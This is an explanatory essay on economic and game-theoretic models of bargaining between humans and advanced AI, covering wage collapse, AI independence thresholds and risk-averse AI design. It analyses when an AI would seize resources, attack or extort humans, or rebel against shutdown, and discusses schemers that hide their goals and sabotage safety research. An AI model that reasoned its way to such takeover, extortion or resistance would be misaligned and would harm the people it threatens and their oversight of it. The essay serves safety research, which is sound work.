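
### Four paths for wages

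Korinek and Suh look more closely at the transition. They assume that all human work consists of small tasks that differ in how much compute a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more of these tasks. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Tasks that only humans can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by about 1% a year but never run out | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
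| Baseline AGI | Run out within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task is automated |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Fall sharply at first, then slowly | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse while there are still tasks that only humans can do. As machines take over tasks, displaced workers crowd into those that remain. If there are too many workers and too few machines, some people do work that a machine could do, and competition pulls everyone's wage down to what a machine would earn. Building more machines raises wages, because it makes the remaining human tasks scarcer relative to everything else. Wages therefore depend on whether automation or investment moves faster. In the bout-of-automation scenario, investment eventually catches up and wages recover.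 Once machines can do every task, human labor is no longer scarce.

The collapse does not come from a lack of growth. In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year.

A scarce natural resource worsens the outlook for workers. When Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario includes one that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, labor is no longer scarce, even though there are always some tasks that only humans can do. Automating research has the opposite effect, because faster technological progress raises the value of all work. Korinek and Suh do not model the two effects together, so their results do not show which is stronger.

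These wage collapses are compatible with Restrepo's claim that workers as a group would gain. Korinek and Suh's workers lose the premium they earned while production still required their labor, whereas Restrepo compares workers' final wages with wages in an economy that never had compute. In both models, human wages end up depending on the cost of having a machine do the same work. Both also assume competitive markets, in which nobody takes resources by force.

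### New jobs and a preference for human work

One reply to these forecasts is that automation has so far come with new kinds of work and higher pay. Smith points out that "digital media marketing" was not a job in 1950, and that the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. If AI creates new tasks for humans as fast as it takes over old ones, humans might always have something to add.

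Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs are new combinations of old tasks. Prompt engineering, for instance, involves deciding what output one wants, writing instructions, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of these before generative AI existed. A machine that could do every basic task could also do a new job as soon as someone invented it. In the past there were always basic tasks that machines could not do, so the past growth of new jobs is weak evidence about a world with AGI. Korinek and Suh do assume, though, that a job is no more than the sum of its tasks.

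In some jobs, it matters whether a human does the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of professional sport, where much of the appeal is human struggle and achievement. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies might reserve jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker for humans, and that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything.

Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human if the AI were good enough. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. Korinek and Suh also note that jobs reserved for humans could become hard to defend, for example if AI judges turned out to be much fairer than human ones. Holding back automation to maximize wage growth would reduce output only slightly at first, but in their simulation the economy eventually loses almost all of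 the output it could have had.

Even if human-made services remained popular, they might do little to preserve a deal with an AI. Humans could still play football and hold religious services for one another after a separation. Suppose these activities are worth 5 to humans with or without the AI. They raise the joint value from 100 to 105, but they also raise the human exit payoff from 10 to 15, so the surplus stays the same. The result would be different if the AI itself wanted human-made things. Salib and Goldstein speculate that an AI trained on human writing might come to prefer that humans do certain tasks.

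When most goods become cheap to produce, spending can shift toward the sectors that still rely on slow human labor, as it shifted away from farming and manufacturing in the twentieth century. Economists call this the *Baumol effect*. Salib and Goldstein suggest that it could support trade between humans and AI for a long time, though the size of the effect depends on how easily buyers can switch to the cheaper goods. It helps a deal survive only if the AI is one of the buyers or gains from the spending.

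### How independent an AI can become before deals end

In Mohseni's model, whether a deal can exist depends on what humans add. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, of which humans get a share x and the AI gets 1 − x. The AI's capability κ (kappa) is the output it gets from each unit of resources when humans fully support it. Its independence θ (theta) is the fraction of that output it could produce with no human contribution, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Humans can support the AI only if they get at least a minimum share m, which sustains their labor, institutions and infrastructure.

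If humans get at least m, the AI produces κ(1 − x). If they get less, it produces only θκ(1 − x). Suppose the AI does not care about humans and they cannot impose any costs on it. If it leaves, it takes all the resources and produces θκ. It therefore gains from a deal with x ≥ m only if

κ(1 − x) > θκ.

Dividing both sides by κ gives x < 1 − θ, so the AI will give humans at most the fraction of its output that depends on them. It will never agree to give them a positive share smaller than m, because it would lose resources and get no help in return.

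Capability cancels out because it multiplies what the AI can produce with and without humans by the same factor. If θ is 0.8 and κ is 1, the AI produces 0.8 alone and 1 − x with human support, so it can give humans up to 0.2 of the resources before working alone would produce more. If κ is 1,000, it produces 800 alone and 1,000(1 − x) with human support, so the limit is still 0.2.

In the maintenance example, suppose the AI has enough resources for 100 units of compute and needs 1,000 maintenance jobs done. If it can do 100 jobs per unit, it would need 10 units for maintenance and have 90 left for its other work, so its independence, θ, is 0.90. Human workers would displace 5 units, so m is 0.05. A deal is possible because m is less than 1 − θ, which is 0.10. If the AI can do 300 jobs per unit, it needs only 3.3 units for maintenance. θ rises to about 0.967, and the AI will give up at most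 0.033 of the resources, which is too little to support the workers. Doubling the value of the AI's other work would double κ but leave θ unchanged.

To find out when deals end, it is also necessary to know what humans need. Mohseni uses the payoff function 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have all the resources and s is 1, so the pre-AI baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. Suppose AI raises s to 10. Humans are then as well off as before when

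1 − e^(−10x) = 1 − e^(−1),

which gives x = 0.10. Thanks to better technology, a tenth of the resources now does as much for humans as all of them did before.

Let the minimum share m be 0.02. Humans end up better off than before AI only if their share exceeds 0.10. Since the AI accepts only shares below 1 − θ, such a deal is possible only if θ < 0.90. Mohseni requires both sides to gain, so no such deal remains once θ reaches 0.90. In general, θ must be below 1 minus the larger of the minimum share and the share that restores the baseline.

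Humans may still accept a worse deal if the alternative is worse again. Suppose they would lose half of their baseline if talks failed, which makes their exit payoff about 0.316. The share that gives them exactly this much solves

1 − e^(−10x) = 0.316,

so x is about 0.038. No deal at all remains once θ reaches about 0.962.

When θ is between 0.90 and 0.962, deals exist, but they all leave humans poorer than before AI. At θ = 0.95, for example, the AI will give up at most 0.05 of the resources. That would give humans a payoff of about 0.39, more than the 0.316 they would get without a deal but well below their original 0.632.

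Both thresholds depend on how productive AI makes the resources that humans keep, as the following table shows. Throughout the table, the minimum share is 0.02 and humans lose half of their baseline if talks fail.

| Productivity of human resources (s) | Independence at which no deal beats the pre-AI baseline | Independence at which no deal exists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.873 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.962 |
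| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When s is 100, humans need only 0.01 of the resources to match their baseline, but the AI has to give them at least 0.02 to keep their labor and institutions going. Every possible deal therefore leaves them better off than at their baseline, until no deal is possible. Growth can delay the end of deals only up to this point. After that, when deals end depends on how little land, food and energy people can live and work on.

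The thresholds also mean that a high θ doesn't show that deals are about to end. Suppose that in the maintenance example the AI's resources grow tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 units of compute, while the 1,000 jobs stay the same. At 100 jobs per unit, the AI could do them itself and keep 990 units, so its independence rises from 0.90 to 0.99. But the workers' upkeep displaces only 5 units, or 0.005 of the total, and the AI still gains from hiring them. Human labor could become a tiny part of the economy, as it does in Restrepo's model, and the AI would still gain from hiring people as long as their work contributed more than their upkeep displaced.

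### What the model leaves open

Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage gives humans something to contribute, which means θ is below 1 in the model. But to keep humans at their baseline, that contribution has to be worth more than the share of resources they need. If humans add 3 percent to an AI's output and need 10 percent of the resources, their contribution is too small.

Even a large contribution may not earn humans a large share. In the example with s = 10, the AI would be completely dependent on humans if θ were 0. But if it also had nearly all the bargaining power, it would offer them only 0.038, equal to their exit payoff. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of parameters. A deal that left both sides better off than before was possible in 62.3 percent of them, but the two sides reached one in only 36.8 percent when the AI did not care about humans. These figures depend on the ranges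 Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

Competition can raise or lower the human share. If several AIs compete to work with the same humans, they can bid the human share up to 1 − θ. If many groups of humans offer the same work to one AI, they undercut one another until each gets only its exit payoff. So unless they bargain together, a million people who can all maintain servers may earn little, even if the AI could not run without maintenance.

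Mohseni's most important assumption is that independence, θ, will rise with capability. Capability cancels out only if θ stays fixed. θ would reach 1 if an AI could do all human work and robots could run the entire supply chain for computing, but it might never get there if new tasks for humans kept appearing. The model shows what would follow in each case, but not which is more likely.

It also simplifies dependence by assuming that humans provide all their support once they receive the minimum share and none below it. In practice, an AI might keep a few thousand technicians and drop everyone else, so a deal could survive for the technicians long after it had ended for most people.

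### Horses and a lost mitochondrion

Horses are the usual example of workers whom comparative advantage did not save. Mohseni notes that the population of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Smith explains that feed had become cheaper, but horses also took up urban land for stables and human time for their care, and people found more profitable uses for both. In terms of the maintenance example, a horse's work still saved something, but its upkeep displaced more than that.

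The comparison with humans is weaker in other respects. Horses never traded with anyone, and their owners decided what work they did, how many to breed and when to get rid of them. Humans own property, and they can learn new jobs and pass laws to protect the resources they need. But these advantages depend on the AI respecting property and law, which it might stop doing if it could do better by leaving. The horse example shows what can happen to workers who cost more than they contribute and have no say in the matter, but it does not show that humans will end up in that position.

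Some very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside the cells of animals and plants, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They have survived inside far larger cells because those cells need them. But Mohseni describes an exception, a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides*, which acquired a chemical pathway that made its mitochondrion unnecessary and then lost it completely.

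The loss of the mitochondrion fits the model well, since the partnership ended because the host acquired a substitute, not because it had grown more powerful. The example is a poor guide to how quickly something similar could happen with AI, because evolution removed the mitochondrion over many generations and without intent, while an AI could look for substitutes on purpose. It also comes from a single lineage, and most complex cells still have mitochondria.

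Even lasting partnerships are not entirely reassuring. Most of the mitochondrion's genes moved to the host cell's nucleus, which gave the host control over it. Domesticated animals are numerous, but people decide how they live and breed. Mohseni argues that a weaker partner tends to survive either because the stronger one still needs it or because the stronger one controls its reproduction. Humans who survived in the second way would have lost the independence they hoped a mutually beneficial partnership would protect.

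## What an AI gains and risks by leaving

Even an AI that needed no human help would not necessarily do well by leaving. Its exit payoff also depends on which resources it would control afterward and how much it would lose in taking them. In Mohseni's basic model, an AI that leaves ends up with all the resources and loses nothing in taking them. In practice, it might end up with fewer resources, or lose a lot in taking more.

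### Working alone, outbidding and seizing

Suppose the world has 100 units of resources, of which an AI controls 60 and humans control 40. Each unit gives its holder a payoff of 1, and the AI needs no human help. If the AI leaves and works with what it already has, its exit payoff is 60 and the humans' is 40. Humans lose whatever the AI was doing for them but keep what they had before AI.

The AI could instead try to seize everything. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of winning, the fight would destroy 20 units, and the loser would get nothing. The AI then expects 80 percent of the remaining 80 units, or 64, and humans expect 16. That is only 4 more for the AI than if it left peacefully, and 24 less for humans.

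An AI's exit payoff is what it expects from its best way of leaving. If its chance of winning were below 75 percent, it would expect less from an attack than the 60 it would get by leaving peacefully, and the human exit payoff would be 40. Just above 75 percent, attacking becomes the better choice for the AI, and the human exit payoff drops to about 20. A small change in the military balance can therefore greatly weaken the human position while barely changing what the AI gets.

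An AI that respected property rights could still take resources from people by outbidding them. Suppose a field yields food worth $1,000 a year to the family that rents it, and an AI could earn $3,000 a year by covering it with solar panels. At any rent between those amounts, the family loses the field, the owner is richer than before and the AI makes a profit. The AI's exit payoff is higher than if it used only its own land, but lower than if it could take the field for free.

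*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the University of Virginia's business school, reports Korinek's view that superintelligent machines or enhanced humans could command a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence, even without violence.

The effect on the human exit payoff depends on what each person owns. According to a summary titled *AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find that if land becomes the scarce resource, real wages fall and landowners collect the gains. Some humans would then be better off after the AI left, while others could no longer afford food. Because the supply of land is fixed, a government could tax these gains and redistribute them without discouraging production. This would protect people only while the government could enforce the tax, including against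 any AI that had bought land.

### What an attack could cost the AI

Salib and Goldstein list several downsides to attacking humans. The AI has to spend resources it could have used for its own goals. Fighting destroys factories, cities and crops that the winner might have wanted. The AI may also lose and be destroyed. And humans who expect to lose can ruin what they still hold, as retreating armies have burned their own crops.

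The risk of losing deters an AI less when it has less to lose. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make a cat video, and an AI uses 20. The AI can gain by buying videos from the person, but it could make 500 videos with the energy the person uses for one. If the person makes 100 videos a day, the AI could make 50,000 by seizing a day's worth of that energy. The post concludes that the AI would try this even with a one in 50,000 chance of success.

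That figure is right only if the AI loses no more than one video when an attempt fails. In the example, the AI trades two hamburgers that take it 10 joules to make for each video, which saves it 10 joules per video, or 1,000 joules a day. A successful seizure would bring it 1,000,000 joules. If failure ended the day's trade, the AI would need at least one chance in 1,000 of success, so the prospect of losing the trade is a weak deterrent. The deterrent would be much stronger if the AI also stood to lose its own energy supply. If that supply was as large as the person's, the AI would need roughly even odds.

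The AI's choice also depends on what it can expect if it stays. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) studies an AI that earns a fixed reward in every period but faces a constant risk that humans will permanently shut it down. It can remove this risk by taking over, but it then takes a one-time loss and also forgoes one period's reward.

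Let the reward be 1 per period, the discount factor 0.99 and the risk of shutdown 1 percent per period. Staying is then worth

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50,

and taking over is worth

0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99,

before subtracting the cost. A takeover pays if it costs less than about 49. If the risk of shutdown were only 0.1 percent, staying would be worth about 91, and a cost of just over 8 would be enough to deter the AI.

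Saklakov assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt led to permanent shutdown, the AI would need about a 51 percent chance of success to justify an attempt when the risk of staying was 1 percent, and about 92 percent when that risk was 0.1 percent, even if the attempt had no other downside.

The ability to shut an AI down can therefore help or hinder a deal. If humans use it only against an AI that attacks, it lowers the AI's payoff from leaving. If they might also use it against an AI that cooperates, the AI has more reason to leave because staying is less attractive.

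### How powerful an AI would have to be to ignore these costs

Salib and Goldstein argue that the losses from a conflict with humans would deter even a "quite powerful" AI. To disregard those losses, an AI would have to be almost certain of winning. It would also need weapons that it could make cheaply and that killed people without damaging anything else it wanted. These weapons would have to act too fast for humans to strike back or destroy their own property. An AI could be far more intelligent than any human and still not meet all of these conditions.

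A similar argument concerns trade. Comparative advantage could make human workers more valuable to an AI as it got better at its own most valuable work. Greater capability might also end the energy shortage that would otherwise give the AI a reason to let humans starve. For example, the AI might develop fusion reactors and then run short of compute instead, though building more chips could make energy the scarce resource again.

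Salib and Goldstein concede that neither reason for peace would hold for an arbitrarily powerful AI. It would lose nothing by fighting if it could attack with trivial effort and risk. And if it were better than humans at everything and had unlimited labor, it would gain nothing from trade. They conclude that cooperation would then be impossible.

Humans might delay that point by becoming stronger. Salib and Goldstein stress that the balance depends on the AI's power relative to humans', so investing in defensive technology could preserve the AI's reasons to cooperate. Humans could also learn skills that complement the AI's work. Both suggestions require human abilities to keep pace with a system that may be improving quickly.

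Deals between humans and an AI could end well before the AI is powerful enough to come through a conflict with almost no losses. Even a large loss will not deter an AI if it stands to gain much more. Losing half the world's data centers might be a disaster for an AI that relied on them but a minor setback for one that could rebuild them in a week.

### How dependence and imposed costs add up

Mohseni makes this comparison precise by adding the costs that humans can impose to the model. Let γ (gamma) be the output that the AI would lose if talks failed, as a fraction of κ, the most it could produce with all the resources. An AI with independence θ then gets κ(θ − γ) by leaving. It prefers a deal in which humans receive a share x, large enough to sustain their work, if

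κ(1 − x) > κ(θ − γ),

which simplifies to

x < 1 − θ + γ.

The most the AI will give humans is therefore the fraction of its output that depends on them, 1 − θ, plus the fraction they could make it lose, γ. If θ is 0.95 and γ is 0.03, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. If humans become less useful to the AI, the limit stays the same as long as the fraction they could make it lose rises by the same amount.

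Capability made no difference when dependence was the only source of leverage. But it matters if humans can do only a fixed amount of damage, because that damage becomes a smaller fraction of the AI's output as the output grows.

Suppose the AI is fully independent, so θ is 1. As in the earlier example, humans would lose half of their pre-AI baseline if talks failed, so they will not accept less than 0.038 of the resources. The minimum share needed to sustain human labor no longer matters, because the AI has no use for that labor. Suppose also that humans can make the AI lose 5 units of output.

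- If the AI can produce 50, γ is 5/50 = 0.10. The AI will leave humans up to 0.10 of the resources, so a deal is possible.
- If the AI can produce 500, γ is 5/500 = 0.01. This is less than 0.038, so no deal is possible.

No deal is possible once the AI's output reaches about 132. For a deal to exist with an AI that could produce 500, humans would have to be able to impose a loss of at least 19.

In these deals, the AI lets humans keep some resources to avoid a fight. Mohseni does not count this as a mutually beneficial relationship, because the AI would do better if there were no humans. The terms are also poor for humans, who need 0.10 of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Even when the AI's output is only 50, the best deal they could get would just restore that position. The AI would also have reason to look for ways to disarm humans, since each reduction in γ would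 lower the maximum it had to give them.

### When a worse threat brings a deal back

One way to restore a deal is to make failure worse for humans. Suppose the AI can produce 500 and humans can still impose a cost of 5, but humans would now lose 90 percent of their baseline if talks failed, instead of half. Their exit payoff falls from 0.316 to about 0.063. The smallest share they will accept solves

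1 − e^(−10x) = 0.063,

so x is about 0.0065. The AI will give up as much as 0.01, so a deal exists again.

Humans are much worse off than when no deal existed. Even at a share of 0.01, they get a payoff of about 0.095, compared with the 0.316 they would have received from a complete breakdown of talks in the earlier case. They should still accept the new deal, because refusing it would leave them with only 0.063.

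The following table shows how the prospect of greater losses keeps deals possible. It assumes that the AI is fully independent and that humans can impose a cost of 5.

| Part of their baseline that humans lose if talks fail | Smallest share that humans accept | AI output at which the last deal disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.064 | 78 |
| 50% | 0.038 | 132 |
| 90% | 0.0065 | 766 |
| 99% | 0.0006 | about 7,900 |

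In the last row, deals remain possible until the AI can produce about 100 times as much as in the first row, but by then humans are accepting barely 1 percent of their former welfare. The existence of a deal therefore shows only that the AI can offer humans something better than what would happen otherwise, not that they are safe.

The AI also has more to gain from bargaining when humans' exit payoff is worse. Mohseni proves that, in the model, increasing the damage humans would suffer from a breakdown never raises their share and may lower it. If the AI can influence that damage, it has an incentive to make its threats more frightening, even if it never intends to carry them out.

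A critic in the discussion under Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) follows this reasoning to an extreme conclusion. Suppose an AI could profit from releasing a pandemic. Humans and the AI might both prefer a deal in which humans pay it not to, but this would be extortion, and the same AI or another one could soon return with a higher demand. As war became less risky for AIs and humans had less to offer, humans might eventually be offered only a painless death in return for not resisting, a deal both sides might still prefer to a fight.

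Barnett replies that even extortion would probably not leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth. Humans might, for instance, still enjoy a comfortable retirement. Barnett acknowledges not having fully defended this view, and extra wealth does not guarantee this outcome. In the calculations above, AI already makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, yet a share of 0.01 leaves humans with only about 15 percent of their pre-AI welfare.

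### Whether an independent AI would leave humans alone

Barnett argues more generally that AIs would have less reason to harm humans as humans became less important. Harming people might become easier, but it would also achieve less. Barnett compares this with hunter-gatherers today, whom most people have no reason to fight because they have almost no influence over the modern world. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies might have a reason to oppose them.

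If this is right, a fully independent AI might leave peacefully, and the human exit payoff would stay at the pre-AI baseline. The formula above does not cover this case, because it gives a departing AI all the resources. If the AI would leave humans what they already had, the two sides could always agree to separate on those terms. The conclusion that deals can become impossible applies to an AI that, without a deal, would take more than humans could accept losing.

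An AI might harm humans without seeing them as rivals, however. People often destroy the habitats of wild animals, not because the animals threaten them but because they want the land. Barnett considers this comparison and gives three reasons why humans might fare better:

- Humans can negotiate, trade and make agreements, which makes it easier to include them in a society run largely by AIs.
- AIs might adopt norms that protect less capable agents, because each of them could one day be weaker than some newer system.
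- Humans might enhance their own abilities or upload their minds to computers, and so remain able to take part in the AI economy.

The ability to negotiate does not by itself give humans anything to negotiate with. Norms among AIs could help humans more. If other AIs would punish an AI that attacked humans, the attacker would face a penalty that humans could not impose alone, which would raise γ. But the critic argues that AIs with no concern for humans could all gain by agreeing to kill them and divide their property, and would be competent enough to reach such an agreement. The disagreement is about whether AIs would value general protection for the weak more than a one-time gain from excluding humans from it. Human enhancement could help people remain useful or defend themselves better, but it might come too late, and perhaps only for those who could afford it.

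Another hopeful argument is that an AI with the whole solar system at its disposal would not bother with Earth. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that the AI would need a reason to give up even a tiny amount of energy. Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth, but it would still lose something. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which he would not necessarily hand over just because he could easily afford to.

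Trade might not provide the reason either. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans who reached the Americas did not always gain more from trading with the people there than from taking their land. Similarly, an AI would gain more from trading with humans than from taking Earth's sunlight only if humans could use that sunlight to produce more of what the AI wanted than it could produce itself.

The size of the solar system would still help humans who could impose some loss on the AI. By the condition above, a fully independent AI would leave Earth its sunlight if taking it meant losing more than about one part in two billion of the AI's total output. Humans would therefore need much less leverage to protect such a small share. This would apply only after the AI had spread across the solar system. While it still relied mainly on Earth's land, metals and power plants, humans would hold a large part of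 everything within its reach.

Mohseni accepts that if an AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from humans, mutual benefit would end but humans would be no worse off than before AI. But if the AI wanted more land, energy and materials than it had, it could make humans poorer just by outbidding them. Whether an independent AI would leave humans alone therefore depends more on whether it wants their resources than on whether it needs humans.

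## What humans can pay and what an AI would accept

If an AI wants resources that humans hold, humans can try to buy its cooperation. If a deal would create a joint value of 100 and humans would get 10 without a deal, they will pay at most 90. The people making the offer may control much less than that.

### Who can make an offer

Suppose the AI's exit payoff is 30 units. Humanity as a whole could provide that much, but the AI is negotiating with the company that built it. The company controls only 5 units and has no right to promise what belongs to other people, firms and governments. So there could be a deal that both humanity and the AI would accept, but nobody who can make it on humanity's behalf.

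Governments could offer more than a company could. But they would have to agree on the offer, and many might doubt that the AI was dangerous enough to justify one. They also could not easily commit future generations to giving up a share of the distant future.

Distrust lowers the ceiling again. Let B be the most that the people at the table can offer, and let q be the probability, in the AI's judgment, that they will pay. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity accepts only if

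qB ≥ a,

where a is its exit payoff. If humans can offer 90 and the AI's exit payoff is 30, the AI must think they are at least one-third likely to pay. A company that can offer only 5 cannot make this deal however much the AI trusts it.

Humans can make up for some distrust by offering more, but they soon have to offer a very large share of future resources. Suppose they offer an AI half of all future resources. The AI thinks they are 50 percent likely to keep the promise, and it halves that figure to 25 percent because they could have faked the evidence it sees. The offer is then worth an eighth of future resources to the AI, which would deter a takeover attempt with a 10 percent chance of success, but not one with a 15 percent chance. Humans who kept the promise would give up half of future resources to avoid a 10 percent risk of losing all of them.

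Humans may also refuse to give an AI what it wants even when they could. What they give might help the AI take over later, for example if it asked for computers that nobody monitored. They could instead spend the money on work from AI systems they already trust. Some goals might also be so repugnant that people would rather risk a takeover than help the AI pursue them.

Who can offer an AI a deal depends partly on what the AI wants. A company needs nobody's permission to keep a model running or to store a copy of it, but only a much larger coalition could offer a share of the world's energy. It is unclear how much current models care about money. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks openly instead of deceiving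 the experimenters, and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money had no more effect than offering to let the model take its objection directly to Fish.

Negotiating can itself leave the AI worse off. The law professor Peter Salib told the publication Transformer that an AI that reveals its misalignment gives its developers a reason to modify it or withdraw it from use. If the AI values that expected loss at 5, an offer worth 3 for a confession is too low. A standing reward for confessions could also encourage an AI to scheme so that it has evidence to sell.

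### AI systems that could not yet win

*Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 Redwood Research essay by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, presents a more hopeful view of deals with AI systems that are misaligned but still weak. A *schemer* is an AI that hides its real goals to gain power. The essay covers schemers with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI should expect more capable successors that may not share its goals.

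In the essay's main example, a company donates money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI reveals how it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research and reports the security flaws it knows about. Most of the money stays invested until humans can check whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

Redwood Research argues that a deal between humans and an early AI could benefit both sides even if the AI always wants more resources. Suppose that without a deal the early AI has a 1 percent chance of controlling the future, a later AI has a 49 percent chance and humans have a 50 percent chance. Under the deal, the early AI gives up its own attempt and helps humans, who promise it a fraction f of the future if they stay in control. The later AI's chance then falls to 29 percent and the humans' chance rises to 71 percent.

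The AI gains if 71f is more than 1, so f must be above 1.4 percent. Humans gain if 71(1 − f) is more than 50, so f must be below 29.6 percent. At the top of this range, the promise is worth 21 times as much as the AI's chance of winning, so the AI would accept even if it thought humans were only 5 percent likely to keep it. The later AI loses what humans and the current AI gain, but it does not exist yet and cannot make a competing offer.

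The range shrinks if the early AI expects its successor to share its goals, because a victory by the later AI is then worth something to it. If it thinks this is 40 percent likely, humans must promise it at least 12.7 percent of the future. If it is certain, the minimum rises to 29.6 percent, which is also the most humans will offer. The two AIs are then effectively one side competing with humans for a fixed total, so there is nothing to gain from trade. Redwood Research thinks many early schemers will care about themselves in particular, or will be unsure what they value, so they could not count on a successor to serve their goals.

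A large range of acceptable deals may still not exist, or one or both sides may not recognize it. Even 1.4 percent of the future is far more than any company can promise. The early AI may be only slightly more useful than an older model that humans already trust, and then its help is worth little. If political leaders would ignore evidence of misalignment, the AI's confession may not be worth much either.

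Deals might also go from unnecessary to insufficient very quickly. A company that can closely supervise its AI may get most of the help it needs without offering anything in return. Once a model has a good chance of taking over, the company may be unable to offer enough for it to accept. If this change happens within a single generation of models, there may be hardly any time when a deal is useful and the company can still offer enough. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve sharply once it can fully automate AI research, so the best time to make a deal may be shortly before then.

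### How attitudes to risk set the price

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, proposes making AI systems risk-averse so that they are much cheaper to pay. A *risk-neutral* AI values a gamble at its average payoff, so it prefers a 50% chance of $100 to a guaranteed $40. A *risk-averse* AI may take the $40, because each extra dollar adds less to its utility than the one before.

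A risk-neutral AI with a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe values rebelling as much as being guaranteed half the universe. To prevent the rebellion, humans would have to offer more than half, even if the AI trusted them completely. If the AI thought they were only 51 percent likely to keep their promise, they would have to offer about 98 percent (0.50 divided by 0.51).

Forethought suggests aiming for an AI whose utility from wealth w, in dollars, is

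u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This is an example of *constant absolute risk aversion*. Utility starts at 0 and approaches 1 as wealth grows, but never passes it. A wealth of $100 gives a utility of 0.63, $400 gives 0.98, and the whole universe gives almost exactly 1.

Now suppose that rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. The expected utility of rebelling is 0.50 × 1 = 0.50. If the AI cooperates, it is 51 percent sure that humans will pay it x dollars and expects nothing otherwise. It therefore cooperates if

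0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50.

Rearranging gives e^(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51, so x must be greater than 100 × ln(51), or about $393.18. An offer of $394 is enough.

More generally, let q be the AI's estimate of the chance that humans pay, p its estimate of the chance that rebellion succeeds, and r its degree of risk aversion (0.01 in the example). The payment must be greater than

(1/r) × ln(q/(q − p)).

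This formula gives a finite payment only if q is greater than p, meaning the AI must think that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. The following table compares what the two types of AI would need, with dollar amounts rounded up.

| Chance that humans pay | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Share of the universe for a risk-neutral AI | Payment for the risk-averse AI |
|---|---|---|---|
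| 90% | 10% | 11% | $12 |
| 90% | 50% | 56% | $82 |
| 51% | 50% | 98% | $394 |
| 90% | 89% | 99% | $450 |
| 90% | 89.99% | 99.99% | $911 |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | No payment is enough |

A risk-averse AI would accept a small payment until its chance of winning a rebellion nearly equals the chance that humans will pay. Beyond that point, no payment is enough. The amount it could win barely matters, because its utility from winning is already close to 1. So an AI that becomes more productive but no more likely to win does not need a larger payment. But an AI that is 99.9 percent sure of winning will rebel unless it is even surer that humans will pay. Forethought accepts that its proposal would not restrain such an AI, and hopes that weaker risk-averse systems could first help humans align it.

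At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. If each running copy of a model doesn't care about payments to the others, humans must pay every copy, and a million copies would cost about $100,000 a day. A large AI company could still afford that, so paying this kind of AI would largely solve the problem of authority.

The AI could also be far less risk-averse. If r were 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the AI would be nearly risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000. It would still accept about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, instead of rebelling. Forethought argues that this could be good value for the work of a superintelligent system.

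Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. The AI in the main example cooperates when it must choose between a 51 percent chance of receiving $394 for cooperating and a 99 percent chance of stealing $10. If its risk aversion, r, were above about 0.07, it would steal the $10.

### Training an AI to prefer safe payments

Developers could describe risk aversion in the documents that shape a model's character, or train the model on hypothetical choices between gambles. Forethought also proposes *resource lottery training*, which uses real money. Developers offer the AI a choice, such as between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, reward the choice that fits the target risk attitude, and let the AI spend what it wins, subject to safety checks.

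Another method, *payment-augmented reinforcement learning*, adds payments to ordinary training. Developers set each payment so that equal rewards add equal amounts of utility. If each reward is supposed to add 0.1, the first payment is $10.54 and the ninth is $69.31, because a richer AI needs more money for the same gain in utility. An AI that learns to maximize its reward then also learns to act as if it had the target utility function.

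*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* suggests that current models are far from this target. In that 2026 study, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued small gambles about 5 percent below their average payoff, and gambles with an average payoff of $10 million about 15 percent below. At that rate, an even chance of $20 million or nothing would be worth $8.5 million to them, while the AI in Forethought's main example would value it at $69.

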